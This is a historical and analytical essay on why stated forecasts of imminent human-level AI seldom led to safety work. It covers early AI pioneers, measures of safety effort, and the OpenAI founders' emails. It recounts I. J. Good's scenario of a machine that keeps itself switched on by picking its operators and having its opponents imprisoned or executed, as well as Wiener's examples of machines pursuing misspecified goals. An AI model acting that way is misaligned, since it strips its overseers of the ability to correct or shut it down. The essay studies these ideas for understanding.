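# Why stated beliefs about imminent powerful AI so rarely led to safety work

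## The steps from a forecast to safety work

Since the first AI programs ran in the 1950s, some of their builders have expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades, and occasionally within a few years. AI safety, the effort to keep such machines harmless and under human control, came later and stayed tiny for most of its history. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that in 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", and that an "explosion" of machine-designed machines would follow. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model). In a post that month, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*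 (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Taken at face value, either statement describes one of the largest events in history as close at hand. Yet for most of the decades between them, few people who said such things put matching effort into safety. Insincerity may explain some of this gap, as may a general human inability to act on the future. But a gap this wide can also arise without much insincerity or folly, because people need more than a forecast to have a reason to change their work.

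### Terms

Human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), means roughly a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. There is no agreement on a more precise definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much stricter test. It requires a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

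The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a single large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. So two people who both say "within twenty years" may have quite different machines in mind, and one may be far more alarming than the other.

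A timeline claim is any public or private statement in which a person or organization says when they expect human-level or stronger AI. Safety effort is the people, money, computing power and published work that go toward keeping advanced AI under control and harmless. Capabilities work makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety. Safety and capabilities work overlap when, for example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and easier to sell.

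Most of this effort aims to prevent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A stubborn fault that engineers fix the next day could meet the European definition but would fall well short of the first one.

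### Six steps

For a timeline claim to end in safety work, the person who makes it has to:

1. mean it, as a belief about the world and not as salesmanship or a figure of speech;
2. expect danger from the machine, as well as the machine;
3. think that useful work on the danger is possible now;
4. be able to afford that work in a career;
5. see it as their own job and not somebody else's;
6. get the money, colleagues and computing power to do it.

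Each of these can fail while the others hold. For instance, someone can expect powerful AI without expecting harm. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

Wanting safety work done also doesn't commit anyone to doing it. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that 72% of respondents thought the field should prioritize safety research more. A respondent can sincerely hold that opinion about the field and still continue with other research, such as making image classifiers faster.

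Ownership can also fail if people regard capabilities work as their contribution to safety. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported Coxon as saying that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible lab and was therefore racing to get there first. If that is accurate, people there could see their work this way. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race itself may be incompatible with the push for safety.

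Now suppose that 70% of people pass each step, counting at each one only those who passed the steps before it. Of 100 forecasters, 70 mean what they say. Of those, 49 also expect danger, 34 think useful work is possible, 24 can afford it, 17 see it as their job, and 12 get the resources:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

The 70% pass rate is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. At that rate a solid majority passes each step, yet only 12% of forecasters complete all six. If everyone passed one of the steps, the total would rise only to 17%. Getting half of all forecasters through would take a pass rate of about 89% at every step. The total would also be 12% if everyone passed five steps and the remaining one stopped nearly nine people in ten. Finding where the losses occur therefore requires evidence about the separate steps, because the size of the gap is consistent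 with either pattern.

A fair objection to this kind of reasoning is that anyone who wants a small number can get one by adding steps, and people tend to forget that the later percentages apply only to those who passed the earlier steps. Someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe within ten years and knows of something useful to do about it is probably more willing than average to take a pay cut. The later pass rates might then be well above 70%, and the gap between stated belief and safety work would need another explanation, most likely a low pass rate at an early step.

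These steps describe only people who start with a forecast. Others can come to safety work without one, because a supervisor suggested the topic or a company was hiring.

### What a timeline claim adds to the case for acting

Steps two and three have a simple expression in numbers. The expected value of one more unit of safety work is roughly

P(arrival in the period) × P(catastrophe given arrival) × share of that risk removed per unit of work × loss if the catastrophe happens

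A timeline claim affects only the first of the four factors. The table below shows how much that matters, assuming a period of twenty years, one researcher-year as the unit of work, and a loss of eight billion lives. The percentages are invented, so only the ratios between the rows are meaningful.

| Forecaster | Arrival within 20 years | Catastrophe given arrival | Share of risk removed by one researcher-year | Expected lives saved |
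|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts AI is near, fears it | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| Thinks AI is near, fears it | 50% | 10% | 0.01% | 40,000 |
| Thinks AI is near, expects it to be safe | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 400 |
| Thinks AI is near, sees almost nothing useful to do yet | 50% | 10% | 0.0001% | 400 |

Raising the probability of arrival from 10% to 50% is a drastic change of mind, and it multiplies the value of safety work by five. The optimist in the third row has the same short timeline as the worrier above but only a hundredth as much reason to work on safety. The optimist also has only a twentieth as much reason as the person in the first row, who doubts that powerful AI is coming soon. Someone who heard only these four people's timelines would guess wrong about which of them should work on safety.

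Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about policy. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance, and the researchers think this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts.

The factors are not independent. A person who expects human-level AI in five years may think the world will be less ready for it, which raises the second factor. The same person may think that five years is too short for research to pay off, or that today's systems resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to be worth studying. These two beliefs push the third factor in opposite directions. But a forecaster can state a date without holding any of these further beliefs.

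The hardest of the four factors to estimate is how much risk a given amount of work removes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate this for computing power, using an economic model in which a lab divides a growing stock of computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. If the extra computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, every capability still arrives on its original date, so the first factor stays fixed and only the risk changes. With the model's baseline settings, shifting computing power this way, with most of the shift early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, a reduction of about a third. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%, a reduction of somewhat over two-fifths.

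Those percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety knowledge builds up and how much it reduces the risk, and no one has data on the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. They are best read as an example of what a person must believe, besides a date for powerful AI, to think more safety work is worth the resources.

### Four ways to count effort

Any claim that people put less effort into safety than their beliefs warranted needs a measure of effort. None of the four common measures (papers, people, money and computing power) is good.

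Papers are the easiest kind of safety work to count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 through 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. The count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where a great deal of safety work appears, and it is often unclear whether papers on neighboring topics such as truthfulness should count as safety. Of the safety papers, 657 concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and only nine concern control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators.

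Counts of safety papers depend on how safety is defined. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a deliberately broad definition, set out in *How we define AI safety*, which includes robustness to noisy data, explainability and undesired bias as well as the control of AI systems. On that definition, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, about 21% of the world total, which implies some 56,000 worldwide. Even so, an earlier ETO study put safety at only 2% of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12%. These shares do not contradict each other, because they are based on different definitions and different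 pools of papers. A writer who wants safety to look neglected or well supplied can therefore usually find a figure to support that view.

Counting people avoids some of this. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, and about 1,100 in 2025. It listed organizations and added up their staff, so it misses anyone outside the listed organizations. One reader replied that dozens of organizations were missing, and the author, who hadn't come across the ones the reader named, agreed to start adding them. University researchers who spend a third of their time on safety are even harder to find. A headcount also counts a new graduate the same as the head of a large laboratory team.

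Spending on safety can be compared in a common unit, but it is poorly recorded. Most philanthropic grants are public, so their funders are easy to identify. The same conference survey found that 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy and ten credited the next most-credited philanthropic funder. By contrast, outsiders know only what a company chooses to disclose about its internal safety spending, and the company decides which salaries count as safety. When salaries rise, a safety budget can also grow without the team growing.

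Compute may be the most telling of the four, at least at the companies that train the largest models, because every hour of it that goes to safety is an hour that customers and capability researchers do not get. A choice that means giving something up is better evidence of belief than a statement. Compute is also the least visible of the four. A lab can promise a share of its computing power without saying what total the share is taken from, and one training run may serve both safety and capabilities. Some useful safety work, such as a mathematical argument or an audit of a company's procedures, also needs hardly any compute.

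The last three measures hardly exist for the early decades, so we have to judge what researchers in the 1960s did about their own forecasts by what they wrote and what they chose to work on.

### When the claims were made

Timeline claims came in two bursts, separated by a long quiet period. Muehlhauser dates the peak of optimism from 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field, to about 1973. He also warns that later writers have exaggerated this optimism. Most early publications contain no forecast, and some of the famous quotations look much weaker in context. Short timelines were a minority view even near the peak. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

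After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Many had watched the early predictions fail. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A search for individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, though it drew on a fairly narrow social circle and may have missed some. Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey until 2005.

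Claims that powerful AI was near became common again in the 2010s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Forecasts by most methods have since moved earlier, although in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, using a demanding definition, still gave a median of 2050, assuming it happens this century. Some leaders of the companies building the systems say one to four years. This time, the forecasts have been accompanied by alarm. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

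The puzzle concerns the optimists of the 1950s and 1960s and almost everyone who has claimed short timelines since about 2010. It mostly doesn't apply to the quiet decades in between. A researcher in 1985 who expected nothing like human-level AI for a century, for example, was acting consistently by doing no safety work.

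## What AI's founders predicted and what they did, 1950 to 1973

The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s can't use that defense if later writers quote them accurately. Most of the famous early forecasts come from three people. Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, helped write the Logic Theory Program, which in 1956 found proofs for theorems in logic. Marvin Minsky worked on AI at MIT. I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War.

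| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Machines handle the full range of problems that people do | "In a visible future" |
| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", then explosive progress | 1978 |
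| 1964 | Minsky | Computers smarter than people in many ways | About 1994 |
| 1965 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect | By 2000, more likely than not |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | The same machine as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* | The general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |

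Muehlhauser's study includes all of these except the 1964 forecast, which comes from *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck 1964), a report on the field for *Fortune*.

As a group, these people were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares old and new forecasts in one much-used collection, where the median forecast puts AI 30 years away. All six forecasts from before 1980 are shorter than that. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than everyone else, the chance that all six would fall below the median would be under 2%. But the sample is small, and Muehlhauser suspects that skeptics at the time had less reason to publish their views. The computer scientists who answered the 1972 survey were much more cautious.

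Two of the ten rows also look much weaker on inspection: Simon's from 1960 and the *Life* quotation.

### Simon's twenty years

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which is one of the most quoted forecasts in the history of AI. The surrounding sentences are about the division of labor, where Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which each task goes to whoever gives up least by doing it.

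Suppose one machine can do the paperwork of ten clerks or the digging of two excavator operators. As long as machines are scarce, the firm will use them for paperwork and leave people on the excavators, even though the machines are better at digging too, because an hour of machine time replaces ten hours of a clerk's work but only two hours of an operator's. Simon expected people to keep the jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face service. He thought they would be "somewhat less involved" in an organization's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

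Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was talking about human-level AI. I think he reads Simon correctly, though comparative advantage alone doesn't establish this, because the doctrine is compatible with machines that are better than people at everything. The literal reading is doubtful because the world Simon predicted is so mild. He forecast that employees would do somewhat more maintenance, which would be an odd prediction from someone who expected machines to match the whole human mind by 1980.

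Simon was plainly optimistic in the 1957 talk. He set no date for machines with the full range of human abilities, but he predicted four narrower achievements, listed by Burck, within ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover an important new theorem and write music of aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In October 1964, with three years to go, Simon still stood by all four predictions. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997.

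Simon studied AI's effect on employment. By 1960 he had done what he called "some armchair analysis" of which occupations would remain in twenty years. He does not appear in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog in 2012. Muehlhauser describes the timeline as incomplete, so it may omit something Simon wrote on the subject. Still, nothing in Simon's quoted forecasts suggests that he expected people to lose control of the machines.

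### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Minsky's genuine forecasts are less precise than Good's but bolder than Simon's. In 1961, at 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within "our lifetime", and he believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed. At a panel discussion that year, he thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was unmoved and asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

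By 1964 Minsky thought a computer smarter than people in many ways would take thirty years. He told Burck that a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, and that "if we loaf, we may never have it".

The most alarming forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* in November 1970. In an article about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months later "its powers will be incalculable". If Minsky said this, he was describing an event that might be only three years away and that nobody would understand, which would make his failure to work on safety very hard to excuse.

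Minsky probably didn't say what Darrach quoted him as saying. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for him.

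Darrach also made errors that anyone can check, such as misspelling Shakey's name throughout and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel around the moon for months without direction from Earth, laying plank bridges over crevices, but the historian Daniel Crevier writes that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

Minsky's denial is good evidence of what he told Darrach but weaker evidence of what he believed. In the 1997 interview he recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. Minsky's published forecasts are a better guide to his beliefs. He predicted "within a generation" in 1967 and "thirty years" in about 1964, both of which point to the 1990s, some twenty years later than the *Life* dates. Darrach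 also reported that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years", but that claim is no better supported than the rest of his article and should also be discarded.

Minsky eventually wrote about the danger, 23 years after he first suggested that machines might surpass us. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, he warned that a slight accident of careless design could lead very powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours.

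### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and recommended destroying all of them. Turing returned to the theme in a 1951 lecture, quoted by lukeprog, saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines "to take control". He offered no remedy in that passage. He died in 1954, two years before the Dartmouth conference.

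Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the most developed warning of the period. In 1949 he wrote, in a passage that Vice reprinted, that every degree of independence we give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He made the full argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published in May 1960.

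Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, starts by rejecting the reassuring idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example is IBM's checkers program. A simple checkers program scores each possible move with fixed weights for things like pieces won and mobility. A learning program periodically reviews past games and works out which weights would have correlated best with winning. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such programs could clearly beat the people who wrote them. In his view, they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

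Wiener then argues that speed makes this dangerous, even if the machine is no more intelligent than we are. Given enough time, we may be able to understand anything a machine does, but that is little help if the machine finishes before we understand it. He compares us to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know to use it until it is too late.

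The last part of Wiener's argument is about goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to choose when to launch missiles could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory left out something we care about. As a remedy, Wiener proposes that we develop our understanding of our machines in step with their performance. The principle is sound, but he doesn't turn it into a research program.

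That September, *Science* printed a reply from Arthur Samuel of IBM, an awkward opponent for Wiener because he had written the checkers program. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote, as quoted by Today in Science History. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

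Samuel's reply works fairly well against one of Wiener's arguments. Wiener claims that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. He supports this by saying that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave has interests of his own before anyone enslaves him, and Samuel could fairly ask where a machine's interests would come from.

Samuel's reply fails, however, against the bottle factory example, where the machine has no will and causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner told it to do. Wiener expected the unpleasant surprises to come from what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives by rule from the programmer's. Samuel was asking whether a machine can want anything, while Wiener was mostly asking whether people can foresee what their instructions will lead to. Samuel's program was evidence for Wiener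 on the second question, since it beat Samuel by methods he had not worked out in advance.

Samuel didn't change his mind. He told Burck in 1964 that people would necessarily stay on top, because they would have to understand thinking better to build better machines. He granted that someone might in theory build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of us, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he still contrasted Wiener's 1960 article with another Wiener paper, which he found "level-headed".

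Wiener's warning received public attention. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping from the time headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Wiener's book on the subject, *God & Golem, Inc.*, came out in 1964, the last year of his life, and won a National Book Award the next year, according to The Marginalian (2019). *Fortune* ran a long feature on the fear that computers would outwit people.

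But much of this public discussion was about a different problem, that people would stop thinking for themselves. When an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was essentially "intellectual laziness". Burck came to a similar conclusion, warning businesses against handing their decisions over to the machine's neat and consistent judgments (Kahn, 2024, *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*). The remedy for this problem is for people to keep thinking, which gave a programmer at MIT or Carnegie nothing in particular to build or test.

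Wiener, the period's most prominent worrier, also made no forecast of human-level AI. He wrote that friends of his expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he wouldn't venture a prediction himself, and he thought that "for a long time at least" the brain would remain better than the machine at some level. Simon and Minsky did give timelines, but they published no comparable worries.

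### Good, who had both

I. J. Good was the exception, because the 1959 report in which he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years also discussed what might follow. He wrote that handing all the problems of science to machines could lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Within a few sentences, three years after the Dartmouth conference, Good had given a short timeline, named a catastrophic risk and stated what safety would require.

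His forecasts were unusually specific. In 1962 he reasoned that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's would then be possible at many times the expense, and a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his central date had moved to about 1994, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

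It is harder to assess what Good did with these beliefs. His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a footnote quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any human intellect. Good then argues that such a machine could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He adds that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

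Good states the safety problem in that one proviso and quickly moves on. Most of the paper presents a "subassembly" theory of the brain, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons work together as units. The theory was meant to help people build the machine, so it was capabilities work. Vinge later complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own argument. Later readers have sometimes made the paper look even less concerned with danger than it is. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* cuts off the sentence about the last invention just before the proviso.

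Good returned to the subject five years later in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), this time proposing an association to deal with the dangers of such a machine. He argued, in a passage lukeprog quotes, that even if the chance of its arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards. This expected-value reasoning doesn't depend on a short timeline, and Simon and Minsky never applied it to the risk in their quoted forecasts.

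He also explained why being ready to switch off the power would not be enough:

- The machine could recommend who should operate it, and advise paying them well.
- It could choose older operators who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.
- It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

Good concluded from this that we must watch the machine's "motivation", as we do with politicians. Wiener had feared that people would notice the problem too late to use the switch. In Good's scenario, the machine makes sure that nobody who controls the switch wants to use it. This suggests work that somebody could have started on how to give a machine the right aims and check that it has them.

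No such association had formed by Good's deadline. AI researchers discussed the consequences of their work at the Serbelloni conference in 1972, but the closest thing to what Good had in mind, the Singularity Institute, wasn't founded until 2000. Good was still thinking about the question in 1982, when he considered whether it might be best to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems involved in making a machine ethical.

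### Was Bostrom right about the pioneers?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the pioneers of AI believed human-level machines were close but mostly didn't contemplate machines that went beyond the human level. He added that they didn't even pay lip service to safety, let alone give it serious thought. An endnote allows for exceptions, including Wiener and a 1970 paper by Good.

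The first part of the charge is too strong for the forecasters. Among Simon, Minsky and Good, only Simon fits it reasonably well. Minsky wrote in 1961 about machines surpassing humans. Good had described machines designing better machines in 1959, and his whole argument depended on that idea.

The claim about lip service also needs qualifying. In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth conference, mentioned "another problem often discussed", which was what to do if machines become smarter than we are and start to take over. He answered that this was "a long way in the future" and might never happen. Samuel thought the concern deserved a rebuttal in *Science*. Both men had heard the concern and rejected it. Shannon's rejection, at least, was consistent with his expectations, because he saw how hard it was to program a machine to solve general problems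 and expected no rapid progress.

Bostrom is largely right, though, that AI's founders gave no serious thought to safety. Leaving Good aside, lukeprog's timeline for 1950 to 1973 lists Turing's lecture, a novel about a military supercomputer that seizes power, and a 1966 argument that rival nations would feel compelled to hand their decisions to such machines. It lists no research project on how to control an advanced AI, by the forecasters or anyone else.

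If we exclude the *Life* quotation and read Simon's 1960 sentence in context, no one in the table is on record as expecting human-level AI within ten years. The remaining forecasts are mostly for 13 to 40 years ahead, often hedged with "may" or "more probable than not". They come from three people who had not persuaded most of their colleagues. Muehlhauser guesses that, had he lived then, a few hours with Simon and Minsky might have won him over, but 40 hours of serious study would probably have left him closer to Shannon's view.

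For people in that position in 1965, a proportionate response would have been an article or two, along with a graduate student or a conference session, rather than a safety laboratory. Good roughly met that standard with his writing, and he asked for more. Simon and Minsky had laboratories and students but produced nothing comparable in these years. That gap is real, but it amounts to a few missing papers by people who gave no sign of expecting disaster. Good did think disaster was possible, yet he still devoted most of his best-known paper to how to build the machine.

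## Were the forecasts cheap talk?

I. J. Good gained little by predicting an intelligence explosion, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. A company founder who tells investors that human-level AI is five years away is easier to doubt, because the claim helps to raise money and the founder gives up nothing by making it. If most timeline claims since 2010 were of this kind, that alone would explain the lack of safety work, since people don't act on forecasts they don't believe.

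### How much a free message can tell

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which an informed sender messages a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. It shows that when the two want different things, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

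Suppose a forecaster has a private estimate of how far away human-level AI is, and listeners think any estimate from 0 to 40 years is equally likely. The forecaster wants listeners to expect AI four years sooner than the private estimate, because a little extra urgency brings in money. The forecaster can't credibly give a precise number, because if listeners took it at face value, the forecaster would subtract four years. Listeners who understood this would add the four years back, and the forecaster would then subtract more.

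Two vague messages can still carry information, "soon" for anything up to 28 years and "later" for anything beyond. Listeners who hear "soon" expect AI in 14 years, the middle of that range, and listeners who hear "later" expect it in 34. Forecasters whose real estimate is 28 years would like listeners to believe 24, which is ten years from both 14 and 34, so they have no reason to prefer either message. Everyone with a shorter estimate prefers "soon". If forecasters want to shift listeners' belief by ten years or more, they all say "soon" and the word carries no information.

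A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a sender can reveal everything to a receiver who wants the same thing, but that only "babbling" (messages that carry no information) is possible when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The same forecast therefore deserves more trust when a researcher makes it to a colleague who is choosing a topic than when a founder makes it to an investor.

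The discount can be large even if nearly all believers speak up. Suppose that 30% of the people who talk publicly about AI really believe it is near. Of these believers, 90% say so, but so do 60% of the rest, because it attracts money. Out of 100 speakers, 27 believers and 42 others say "soon", so the chance that someone who says it also believes it is

27 / (27 + 42) ≈ 39%

Hearing the forecast raises the chance that the speaker really believes it by only nine percentage points. Not hearing it is more informative, because only three of the 31 people who don't say "soon" are believers.

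A sacrifice is better evidence of belief. If 30% of believers would stop paying into a pension because of AI, but only 3% of other people would, then seeing someone stop raises the chance that they're a believer from 30% to 81%. Seeing someone keep paying lowers it only to about 24%, because most believers keep paying too. These percentages are invented, like the earlier ones, but whenever few believers make a sacrifice, making it is stronger evidence than not making it. Sacrifices can therefore confirm that some people are sincere, but people who make none may be sincere too.

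### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

If the public forecasts were only a sales pitch, the forecasters' private messages should differ from them. Musk v. OpenAI offers an unusual chance to compare the two. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk later fell out with the others and sued in 2024, and many of their early emails became public through court filings and OpenAI's website.

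The public and private statements about danger match. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk told OpenAI's leaders in 2016 that the progress of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him extreme stress.

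The emails also include a private forecast that Sutskever sent Musk in July 2017. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. That put AGI at around 2023 to 2025, which was at least as bold as anything OpenAI was telling the public.

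But Musk was OpenAI's largest donor, and the email was part of a case for buying much more computing power. A private message to a funder should be discounted about as much as a public one to investors. A message from September 2017 is better evidence because it put money at risk. In it, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they were worried that the proposed company structure could give him absolute control over AGI, and they compared the result to a dictatorship. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the nonprofit. If they had thought of AGI as a slogan, they would have had little reason to provoke their main donor over who would control it, although wanting control of a promising company could also have been a motive.

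They also thought about money. In a 2017 journal entry that the lawsuit made public, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. A journal has no audience to persuade, so the entry is good evidence that he had a financial motive. It does little to show that he didn't believe in AGI, because someone who expects to help build the most valuable technology in history can reasonably expect to get rich from it.

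The clearest mismatch between public and private statements is about openness. In its launch announcement, OpenAI stressed publishing research and sharing it with the world. Less than a month later, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. The public was misled about this, but the exchange suggests the founders took their forecast seriously, because they were already planning what to do as AGI approached.

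The trial did not settle what the founders believed or intended. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Jurors never got to weigh whether the founders had broken their promises to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

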